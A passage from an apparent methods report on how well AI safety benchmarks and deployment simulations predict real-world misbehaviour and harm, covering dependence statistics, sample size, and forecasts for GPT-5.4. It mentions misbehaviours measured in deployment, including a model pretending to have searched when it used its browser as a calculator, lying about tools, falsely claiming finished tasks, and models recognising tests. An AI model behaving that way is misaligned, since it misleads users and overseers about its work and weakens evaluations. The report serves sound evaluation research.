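A similar bend in a plot of f against benchmark score would suggest that hazard changes only above or below a certain score. Distance correlation could be just as large but wouldn't show where the change occurs. After seeing the bend, the auditor could write down the suspected threshold and test it on models that weren't used to find it. Breiman and Friedman suggest replacing a fitted curve with a simple function that it resembles, then rerunning ACE to see how much worse the fit becomes. They also suggest refitting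 on random subsets of the data to see whether the shape is stable.

Buja and Kass note that the smoother turns a jump into a steep but continuous stretch, so the plot shows only roughly where a threshold is.

They also show that the shapes of f and g can mislead. For points scattered evenly over a disc, Pearson's coefficient is zero, the maximal correlation is 1/3, and the best f and g are both parabolas. Average hazard is the same at every score, and the parabolas reflect only that hazards vary more widely at middling scores. If the disc is stretched into an ellipse, the best functions remain parabolas until Pearson's coefficient reaches 1/4, then abruptly become straight lines. Two similar panels of models could therefore produce very different plots. An auditor who sees a U-shaped f should check the original data before concluding that average hazard is U-shaped.

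Statisticians disagree about whether to require the outcome transformation g to be increasing. Domanovitz and Erez quote Hastie and Tibshirani, who argue that analysts need an increasing g to turn a prediction of g(Y) back into a prediction of Y. They also quote Breiman, who saw little to gain from the restriction and wrote that finding a transformation that changes direction "can lead to interesting scientific discoveries". For a safety audit, it makes sense to fit g with and without the restriction. If the correlation is high only when g changes direction, the score does not separate more harm from less.

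### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, wanted a coefficient that is 1 only when Y really is a function of X. Sort the models by score, and let rᵢ be the rank of the i-th model's hazard, with 1 for the lowest. If there are no ties,

ξ = 1 − 3Σ|rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1)

where the sum runs over the n − 1 pairs of neighbours. If hazard depends smoothly on the score, models with neighbouring scores have similar hazards, so the jumps in rank are small and ξ is high. If the two are unrelated, the jumps are larger, and the average of ξ over all shuffles is exactly zero.

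For the five models in the first table, the hazard ranks in order of score are 4, 5, 2, 3 and 1. The jumps are 1, 3, 1 and 2, which sum to 7, so ξ = 1 − 21/24 = 0.125. The largest possible ξ for n models is (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.5 for five models and 0.86 for 20. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 52 give a ξ of at least 0.125, so the p-value is 0.43.

ξ responds more clearly to a hump. Suppose nine models, in order of score, have hazard ranks 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Spearman's coefficient is only 0.17. The jumps add up to 15, so ξ = 1 − 45/80 = 0.44, out of a possible 0.70.

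Reversing the hazard ranks does not change the size of the jumps between them, so ξ cannot show whether hazard rises or falls with the score. Zumel, in *Exploring the XI Correlation Coefficient*, warns that even a negative ξ does not indicate a falling relation. ξ does depend on which quantity is treated as a function of the other. With unlimited data from a symmetric hump, ξ is 1 for hazard as a function of score but 0.25 for score as a function of hazard, because each level of hazard is compatible with two scores. Chatterjee made ξ asymmetric on purpose. An auditor who wants to predict hazard should sort by score.

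The asymmetry can also expose flaws in the data. Chatterjee reanalysed 700 measurements of sweet peas that Francis Galton collected in 1875. Pearson's correlation between the diameters of mother and daughter peas is about 0.35, and ξ is 0.11 for daughter as a function of mother. In the other direction, ξ is 0.92 because almost every recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter. Chatterjee attributes this pattern to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. A ξ close to 1 in an audit would be a reason to suspect a similar problem.

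ξ is less easily fooled by clusters than maximal correlation is. Chatterjee simulated 200 points in two nearly separate clusters, with no relation inside either, and obtained 0.99 from ACE but 0.48 for ξ.

It does no better on rare disasters, however. With unlimited data, ξ converges to

ξ(X, Y) = ∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t | X)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t)

where 1{Y ≥ t} is 1 if harm reaches level t and 0 otherwise, and μ is the distribution of harm. The numerator measures how much the chance of reaching each level varies with the score, and common levels of harm get more weight than rare ones. In the rare-disaster example, ξ is 0.98. The level of 100 units has a weight of only 0.005, so the coefficient almost entirely reflects that low scorers cause 1 unit and high scorers usually cause none.

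Very different relations can also have the same ξ. Limbach (2026), in *Dependence functions based on Chatterjee's rank correlation*, plots three visibly different patterns that all have ξ = 0.25. *Correlations with tailored extremal properties* (2020) develops variants that reach their maximum only for functions of a chosen shape. A variant that reached its maximum only when hazard always falls as the score rises would be closer to what a safety benchmark is supposed to show, although Spearman's coefficient already gives the direction of the relation.

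In small samples, ξ can be higher for noise than for a real relation. Zumel drew ten points from a noisy cosine curve and ten with no relation, and ξ was 0.06 for the curve and 0.12 for the noise. With 500 points, ξ was 0.27 for the curve and almost zero for the noise.

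## How many models does a dependence test need?

Most of the audits described earlier compared 12 to 24 models. With 20 models, Pearson's coefficient can reliably detect only a strong linear relation, and tests for general dependence often need more data than Pearson's does.

*A Comparative Simulation Study on the Performance of Nonmonotonic Tests in Psychology* (Perez Alonso, 2021) gives the formula for testing whether a Pearson correlation r differs from zero: t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²). With 20 models (n = 20), the result is significant at the 5% level only if r is at least 0.44 in absolute value. A true correlation of 0.44 would reach significance only about half the time, because sampling error pushes the estimate below the true value about as often as above it.

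The usual way to plan a sample size relies on Fisher's transformation, F(r) = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, use for their own Pearson tests. The sampling error of F(r) is about 1/√(n − 3) whatever the true correlation ρ. For 80% power, the number of models must therefore be about

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84)/F(ρ))²

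This gives 14 models to detect a correlation of 0.7, about 30 for 0.5, 85 for 0.3 and 194 for 0.2. By the same formula, the audit by Wang and colleagues, with 18 models, had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62 or more.

If the true correlation is 0.3, a panel of 20 models has a 25% chance of producing a significant result. Any significant estimate will be at least 0.44 in absolute value, nearly 50% larger than the true value. Small panels therefore tend to exaggerate the correlations they detect. Some apparent correlations also disappear when researchers add models, as one seven-model correlation in that audit did.

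### The cost of looking for everything

A test that can detect every form of dependence has less power to detect any one form than a test designed for it. Suppose a test adds up ten squared correlations between unrelated features of score and hazard, with equal weights, and only one of the ten correlations is real. If there are enough cases for a test of that correlation alone to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the combined test has only about a 42% chance, because the other nine add noise. The combined test would need about twice as many cases to reach 80%.

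Distance correlation and HSIC include far more than ten features, but they give simple shapes more weight than complicated ones. Those weights determine how much power the tests lose on straight-line relationships and how much they gain on other relationships. Statisticians usually estimate these losses and gains by simulation.

### Lines, humps and changes in spread

*Beyond Pearson's Correlation* (Karch, Perez-Alonso and Bergsma, 2024) has the most useful simulations for this purpose because they include samples as small as 10 and 20. The simulations cover 360 combinations of five sample sizes, six types of relation, three strengths and four error distributions, with 10,000 datasets for each combination. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each of four tests was significant at the 5% level.

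| Relation | Cases | Pearson | Spearman | Distance correlation | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line explaining 10% of variance | 20 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| | 50 | 64 | 59 | 58 | 29 |
| | 100 | 91 | 89 | 88 | 55 |
| Hump explaining 45% of variance | 20 | 19 | 8 | 36 | 34 |
| | 50 | 23 | 9 | 80 | 73 |
| | 100 | 24 | 9 | 99 | 97 |
| Change in spread only | 20 | 24 | 11 | 37 | 57 |
| | 50 | 25 | 11 | 68 | 96 |
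| | 100 | 26 | 11 | 97 | 100 |

Distance correlation was almost as powerful as Pearson's coefficient at detecting the line, while HSIC with a Gaussian kernel needed about twice as many cases. The hump in the table is strong. With 100 cases, distance correlation detected a weaker hump, which explained only 10% of the variance, in 32% of datasets, compared with 88% for a line of the same strength.

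Pearson's coefficient can detect some curved relations more often than nonlinear tests do. Karch and colleagues also simulated a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, like a learning curve. When the curve explained 10% of the variance in 150 cases, Pearson's coefficient detected it 87% of the time, distance correlation 82% and HSIC 45%. HSIC never trailed Pearson's coefficient by more than these 42 percentage points in the study. Distance correlation never trailed it by more than 7, and Karch and colleagues recommend distance correlation when analysts don't know what shape to expect.

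The last three rows of the table are for a heteroscedastic link. Average hazard is the same at every score, but each model's hazard differs from that average by a random amount multiplied by how far its score is from the middle. HSIC does much better than distance correlation here, and would reach 80% power between 20 and 50 models. Pearson's coefficient is significant in about a quarter of datasets at every sample size. Yu and Hutson warned about this kind of rejection. Their τ² is 3 for this link, which implies a rejection rate of 26% at any panel size.

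An auditor shouldn't expect HSIC to do as well on real heteroscedastic links, because this one is extreme. Models in the middle of the range have almost identical hazards, while those at either end can be far above or below average. A milder link might have normally distributed hazards, with a standard deviation twice as large among high scorers as among low scorers. The F-test, which is designed to compare two such variances, would detect the difference only about half the time with ten models in each group, and would need about 19 in each for 80% power. A general dependence test would probably need more. Rare disasters are even harder to detect, because many panels contain none, as shown earlier.

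### Heavy tails and stranger shapes

In *Nonparametric Tests for Independence*, Herwartz and Maxand (2018) compared distance covariance with three rank-based tests. For normal data with a correlation of 0.4, distance covariance had 21% power with 10 cases, 79% with 50 and 98% with 100. They then gave both variables Cauchy distributions, whose tails are too heavy for a finite average, while keeping the same dependence between the ranks. The power of distance covariance fell to 32% with 50 cases and 39% with 100, while a test related to Spearman's coefficient still had 80% and 97% power at those sample sizes.

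If a few models cause nearly all the harm, replacing the hazards with their ranks before computing distance correlation should recover much of the lost power, but the ranks no longer show how much worse the worst models are. Ranking also does not help when the statistic is poorly suited to the relationship being tested. On 100 points lying exactly on a parabola, the Spearman-type test was significant only about 30% of the time, whereas the distance covariance test was significant every time.

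In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish dependent from independent samples. Their best network takes as input a small greyscale image of the scatter plot and the values of 19 existing statistics. They trained it on independent data and on 20 shapes of dependence, including lines, parabolas, hearts and spirals. On new samples of those shapes, its average power was 53% with 30 points, 70% with 50 and 86% with 100. The best existing test reached 82% with 100 points.

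These averages depend on the shapes and noise levels that Geenens and colleagues chose, and hazard is unlikely to follow some of those shapes, such as the spiral. The averages still suggest that a better statistic cannot make up for a small panel of models, since even a network trained on the same shapes missed almost half of the relations with 30 points. The rank correlations tended to detect straight-line relations more often than the network did.

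The simulations by Kontemeniotis and colleagues mostly concern false alarms. With 15 pairs of distributions and between 50 and 10,000 cases, the permutation test for distance correlation kept its false-alarm rate close to 5%. Partial distance correlation is supposed to adjust for a third variable, but when they added such a variable to two otherwise unrelated quantities, the test failed to keep the 5% rate for any of the 15 pairs. Pearson's partial correlation failed for only one. Both methods failed when the third variable had a nonlinear influence on the other two. An auditor who wants to adjust for general capability therefore cannot assume that the distance-based version is safer, even with a very large panel of models.

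### Chatterjee's coefficient

Chatterjee's ξ needs far more data than the other measures to detect a weak relation. Shi, Drton and Han (2022), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, studied relations that weaken in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Pearson's coefficient and three older rank tests for general dependence keep roughly constant power as n grows. They proved that the power of the ξ test falls towards its false-alarm rate, so it eventually does no better than chance.

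In one of their simulations, 500 pairs of normal values had a correlation of about 0.18. The older tests detected it about 95% of the time, while ξ detected it only 10% of the time.

For normal data, ξ is about 0.55ρ² when the correlation ρ is small, so halving the correlation cuts ξ to a quarter. The sampling error of ξ is about √(0.4/n) when score and hazard are unrelated. Detecting half the correlation therefore takes 16 times as many models with ξ, but only four times as many with Pearson's coefficient. At a correlation of 0.3, ξ is only 0.05, and a one-sided test using it needs roughly 1,000 models for 80% power, while Pearson's needs 85.

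ξ does better on relations that change direction several times. With 500 cases, it detected a W-shaped relation 72% of the time, against 64% to 65% for the older tests, and it was also ahead on a cosine wave. A safety benchmark with a W-shaped relation to hazard would be hard to use, however, and no panel has 500 unrelated models.

### Scores in a narrow range

A null result can also come from a panel of models that are too similar. Developers may release only models that pass a safety threshold, or scores may bunch near the benchmark's ceiling. Suppose score and hazard have a correlation of r across all models, but the panel's scores have only a fraction u of the full standard deviation. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, selecting models by score changes neither the slope nor the scatter. On a scale where hazard originally had a variance of 1, the line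 now accounts for r²u² and the scatter still accounts for 1 − r². The correlation in the panel is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.31 when the spread of scores shrinks to a third, so the number of models needed to detect it with 80% power rises from 14 to 79.

Narrowing the range weakens nonlinear tests even more, because a smooth curve is nearly flat close to its peak. For example, if a parabolic hump explains 45% of the variance in hazard over the full range, but the panel covers only the middle third, the curve's height within the panel is a ninth of its original height. Its variance is then 1/81 of the original, and the hump explains about 1% of the variance in hazard. A straight line that explained 45% over the full range would still explain about 8%.

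Formulas can estimate the correlation across the full range of scores from the correlation in the panel, but they magnify the sampling error along with the estimate. Adding models with more varied scores gives the test new information. If those models are also older or less capable, however, the auditor has to separate the effect of capability from the link between score and hazard.

### Noisy measurements

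Measurement error weakens correlations too. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in score and hazard are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 for the score and 0.5 for the hazard, a true correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.7 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.41, and the auditor needs 44 models instead of 14.

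Noise in the score weakens a hump-shaped relationship more than a linear one. If scores and errors are normally distributed, a score reliability of 0.7 multiplies a linear correlation by √0.7, or 0.84, but it multiplies the correlation between hazard and the squared deviation of the score by 0.7. Errors in the score also blur a threshold by putting some models on the wrong side of it.

Noise and a narrow range together weaken the observed correlation more than either does alone. Suppose the real differences in score shrink to a third, as before, while the measurement errors stay the same size. The reliability of the score then falls from 0.7 to 0.21 and that of the hazard from 0.5 to 0.36. The observed correlation is only 0.08, so the auditor would need about 1,100 models to detect a relation even though the true correlation across all models is 0.7.

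Measuring each model's harm rate more precisely can be easier than adding more models. Suppose true harm rates average 5 per 100,000 conversations, with a standard deviation of 2 across models, and an auditor reads 100,000 conversations with each model. Chance variation in the counts has a variance of about 5 and the real differences have a variance of 4, so the reliability is 4/9, or 0.44. Reading a million conversations with each model raises it to 0.89. If the true correlation is 0.7 and the benchmark score's reliability is also 0.7, the larger sample cuts the number of models needed from 50 to 24.

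### Models from the same developer

All these sample sizes assume that each model is an independent case. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, and some are variants of the same model. Models from different developers can also be related, for example when one company fine-tunes another's openly available model.

A permutation test requires exchangeability, which means that if score and hazard were unrelated, every pairing of scores with hazards would be equally likely. Shuffling individual models breaks up developer families, so the shuffled data no longer resemble real data in which score and hazard are unrelated. Suppose a panel has four models from each of five developers, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.5 in score and at 0.5 in hazard, but score and hazard are unrelated. Pearson's coefficient then varies more than it does across the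 shuffles, and a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm about 15% of the time.

Distance correlation is especially vulnerable to near-copies because it rises when models with similar scores also have similar hazards, as near-copies do. In the earlier example of 50 models at five points on a parabola, if the ten models at each point were near-copies from one developer, the panel would contain only five independent cases. The test would then be significant for all 30 ways of assigning the five hazard values to the developers.

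One remedy is to shuffle whole developers instead of models, which is simplest when each developer has the same number of models. Five developers allow only 120 arrangements, and the test's power is close to that of a study with five cases. Another option is to shuffle hazards within each developer's models. Five developers with four models each allow nearly 8 million such arrangements, but the test then checks only whether the score distinguishes between models from the same developer.

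Cluster resampling gives a more realistic confidence interval. The analyst draws developers at random with replacement, keeps all the models of each developer drawn, recomputes the coefficient, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the coefficients forms the interval. Wang and colleagues used this method to get their wide interval for AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks.

Intervals based on a handful of developers can still be too narrow, because so few clusters give a poor estimate of how much developers differ. The method also works better for Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients than for distance correlation, because a developer drawn twice contributes exact duplicates of its models, which raise distance correlation just as near-copies do.

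### Trying several tests

An auditor with a disappointing Pearson correlation may be tempted to try other statistics until one is significant. If score and hazard are unrelated, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, and 20 have a 64% chance. Five statistics, three versions of the hazard (raw, logged and ranked) and two versions of the score make 30 combinations. Tests on the same data tend to agree, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than the 79% that 30 independent tests would give, but still well above 5%.

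Karch and colleagues give an example with real data from 80 people aged 4 to 25, whose ability to tell emotions apart seems to fall and then rise with age. Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients gave p-values between 0.115 and 0.181, while distance correlation gave 0.041 and HSIC gave 0.024. An analyst who ran all five tests without a plan would need a p-value below 0.01 under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. None of the five p-values is that low, although the original study, which had a larger sample, also supported a U-shape.

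The Bonferroni correction for 30 analyses lowers the significance threshold to 0.0017, which raises the number of models needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power from 85 to about 170. Repeating all 30 analyses within every shuffle, as suggested earlier for a search over kernels, can require fewer models because it accounts for how correlated the analyses' results are.

Combining two tests chosen in advance loses much less power. Karch and colleagues paired Pearson's coefficient with the Heller-Heller-Gorfine test, another distance-based test of general dependence, and doubled the smaller p-value. The pair's power was at most 11 percentage points lower than that of Pearson's alone. With 20 cases, the pair detected the change in spread 60% of the time, slightly more often than HSIC.

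Testing many benchmarks raises the same problem. Suppose an auditor compares 40 benchmarks with one type of harm across 20 models. Ten of the benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.3 with the harm, and the other 30 are unrelated to it. On average, Pearson's test will pick out 2.5 of the ten and 1.5 of the 30, so more than a third of the benchmarks it picks out will be unrelated to the harm. A more sensitive statistic may not help. When Kontemeniotis and colleagues searched 400 simulated variables for the ten that affected an outcome, distance correlation with a permutation test found more of the ten than any other method they tried, but it also selected the most irrelevant variables.

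Karch and colleagues advise analysts to name one main test in advance and to treat a significant result from any other test as a hypothesis to check on new data. For AI models, the new data could come from later releases, preferably from developers outside the original panel.

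## How well have evaluations predicted real outcomes?

Researchers can use a later model release to test a forecast as well as a correlation, if they record the forecast before seeing the outcomes. Williams and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-5.4, comparing predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates in real use. Two biology studies measure what people without training can do with a model's help, which is closer to harm.

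### Forecasting GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, a method they call "deployment simulation". A grader based on GPT-5 checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results. After the model's release, the same grader checked its real replies. The comparison used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

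The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that a typical forecast made by simulating deployment was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest errors were about ten times that. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

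Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues established this by having GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. They estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

### Why 0.91 is not enough

As the first section noted, the pooled correlation of 0.91 between the logs of predicted and realised rates could arise largely because some misbehaviours are consistently more common than others.

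The simulation's predictions can be checked directly against the published rates for GPT-5.4. The table compares the simulation, across the 20 categories, with a no-change forecast, which assumes that each misbehaviour is exactly as common with GPT-5.4 as it was with GPT-5.2.

| Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Correlation of logged rates | Correlation of raw rates |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 0.88 | 0.87 |
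| No change from GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The no-change forecast does about as well on the logarithmic scale and better on the raw one. It uses no information about the new model, so its correlations are high only because some misbehaviours are always more common than others. Per 100,000 replies, for example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each fabricated facts more than 250 times and produced extremist content fewer than five times.

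The official comparison of the two forecasts reached a similar result. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20) because a transcription error made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The error gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 74 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

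An auditor has to look at changes within each category to tell whether the simulation distinguishes between models. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between the predicted and realised changes in logged rates is only 0.39. It rises to 0.73 without calculator hacking, whose rate more than tripled when the simulation had predicted a steep fall. Both correlations may be somewhat too high, because the predicted and realised changes start from the same measured rate for GPT-5.2, and any error in that rate shifts both changes in the same direction.

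A cleaner comparison is between the real change and the change predicted by two simulations, one of the old model and one of the new. For nine categories of disallowed content, the study reports simulated and real rates before and after each of the three releases. Across these 27 cases, the correlation between predicted and real changes is about 0.60. The simulation therefore provides some information about how a new model differs from the last one, but considerably less than a reader would infer from the 0.91 correlation.

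Distance correlation and HSIC would not solve this problem, because differences between categories are a real form of dependence. To test what the simulation adds, the analyst should shuffle outcomes only between releases in the same category, as an auditor can shuffle hazards within each developer's models.

### What the logarithm changes

Because logarithms turn ratios into differences, Pearson's coefficient on the log scale measures whether forecasts and outcomes agree in proportion. On the raw scale, it depends mainly on the most common categories. Four of the 20 categories account for about three-quarters of the variance in GPT-5.4's raw rates.

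Which of GPT-5.4's two largest forecast misses is worse depends on whether the error is measured as a ratio or a difference. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but by only 33.5 cases per 100,000 replies. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by only a factor of 2.5, but it missed nearly six times as many cases, with 127.2 per 100,000 replies forecast and 322.3 observed.

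| Categories included | Correlation of logged rates | Correlation of raw rates |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Without calculator hacking | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Without fabricated facts | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Leaving out calculator hacking improves only the logged correlation, and leaving out fabricated facts improves only the raw one. The logarithmic scale is better for early warning of a new kind of failure, because a rare misbehaviour that becomes 20 times as common stands out on it. The raw scale is better for tracking the total number of bad replies. Neither scale takes severity into account, so an invented fact about a film and sexual content involving a minor each count as one case.

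The correlation on the logarithmic scale also does not detect a consistent error in the size of changes. Suppose a rate always quadruples when the forecast doubles. The points lie exactly on a line on that scale, so the correlation is 1, but a developer who relied on the forecasts would be unprepared for every large increase.

### Predicting the direction of a change

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover only the nine categories of disallowed content. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

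These percentages correspond to 12 of 13 changes for the simulation and 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Three of the 13 changes concern extremist content, for which Challenging Prompts found no failures in any of the four models. It therefore predicted no change for these three, and the study counts such ties as wrong. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times.

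Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so accuracy across all 27 changes is more relevant to a developer. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 changes, and Challenging Prompts 16. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 and Challenging Prompts on 16. Many of those 24 changes were so small that chance could have decided their direction, but the comparison suggests that the simulation's main advantage was in extremism, where Challenging Prompts had stopped registering anything.

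The rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A test on which every model gets a perfect score could not have predicted this increase, but a large sample of ordinary conversations still contained a few failures.

When the simulation correctly predicted the direction of a change, it usually understated the size, as it did in ten of the 12 cases. For example, hateful content became 3.3 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the simulation predicted a factor of 1.7. Some understatement is expected because the cases were selected by how much the real rate changed, which favours cases where chance exaggerated the change.

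Williams and colleagues also compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates. For each category, they fitted a line to data from the three earlier models and used it to convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates. The simulation was closer in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

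### A fixed test compared with real rates

Challenging Prompts is the part of the study most like an ordinary safety benchmark, and the published figures form a small version of this report's opening table. The table below shows two of the nine categories. Both quantities are failure rates, so a good test's results would correlate positively with the real rate.

| Model | Violent wrongdoing: failures on test | Violent wrongdoing: real cases per 100,000 | Non-violent wrongdoing: failures on test | Non-violent wrongdoing: real cases per 100,000 |
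|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

Spearman's coefficient is 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing and −0.8 for violent wrongdoing, where the model with the fewest failures on the test had the highest failure rate in real use. The average over the eight categories in which the test found any failures is about 0.35.

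Four models are too few to establish any of these correlations. Even if the two rankings matched perfectly, the two-sided p-value would be 2/24, or 0.08. The negative coefficient could therefore be due to chance. It could also plausibly arise because earlier models failed on these prompts, and a developer can fix those failures while new ones appear elsewhere.

Another weakness of many conventional tests is that models can recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A simulated deployment would therefore give a model little opportunity to recognise a test and behave better because of it.

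### Public conversations instead of private ones

Outside auditors cannot sample OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply. They used a grader to label the replies in 19 categories and compared the resulting rates with those in real use.

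The pooled correlation was 0.65. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The predictions could still separate common failures from very rare ones.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared the models within each category, a comparison that the figure of 0.91 doesn't include. They ranked the five models by WildChat rate and by real rate, and the Spearman coefficient between the two rankings averaged 0.57 over 18 categories (p = 0.00002 in a permutation test). With only five models, a single category would be significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings matched or reversed perfectly, so the evidence comes from the positive average across many categories.

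This average measures what someone choosing between models would want to know, which the pooled correlation doesn't. But it is based on five models from one developer, and the 18 categories are not independent tests, because a model with generally better safety training would probably rank well in many of them. In the related analysis by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower rate, compared with 50% for guessing.

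WildChat worked much less well for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors, measured as ratios, were about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. People used the older versions of ChatGPT mostly for short exchanges, so WildChat contains few long tasks that a model could misreport. The six categories account for about three-quarters of all the misbehaviour that the grader found in GPT-5.4's real conversations.

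The same study found a much higher correlation between two rankings of models. For the first, Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts by 15 models from four developers. The second came from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models they could compare, Spearman's coefficient was 0.97. This is evidence only of convergent validity, because neither ranking uses data on what the models did in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, in which case Petri's overall score may be less informative about rare, serious misbehaviour than its design implies.

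### Graded misbehaviour is not harm

Both OpenAI studies used a grader's labels as the outcome, and nobody checked whether users believed fabricated facts, followed dangerous advice or were hurt by insults. The studies therefore provide criterion validity for predictions of misbehaviour. They don't show whether misbehaviour leads to harm, which probably differs between categories.

Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome can also inflate the agreement between them. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 as harassment but only one as extremism. Those false alarms appear in both the simulated and the real rates, so they raise the pooled correlation without reflecting any misbehaviour. Human labels for a sample of the real replies would show how large this effect is.

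The method cannot measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and the most serious harms may be at least that rare. For these, researchers have to measure an earlier step toward harm, such as whether a model makes a dangerous task easier.

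### Two studies of novices in biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in their own specialities. Many people took such scores as a sign that AI could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. Two studies of AI models from 2025 tested parts of that inference and found very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. In one condition, participants could use several leading AI models and the internet. In the control condition, they had only the internet. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions. The researchers randomly assigned another 47, who had a technical background, to one condition each.

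Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. The AI users did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a virology design task, they scored 0.53 and the control group scored 0.58. Everyone doing that task had received the key scientific paper, so an AI model had less to add.

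*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices do biology work. The researchers randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

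| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based problems: accuracy | about 17% | about 5% | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Laboratory: cell culture only | 68.8% | 55.3% | risk ratio 1.25 (p = 0.059) |

Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks. The interval is so wide that AI access could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

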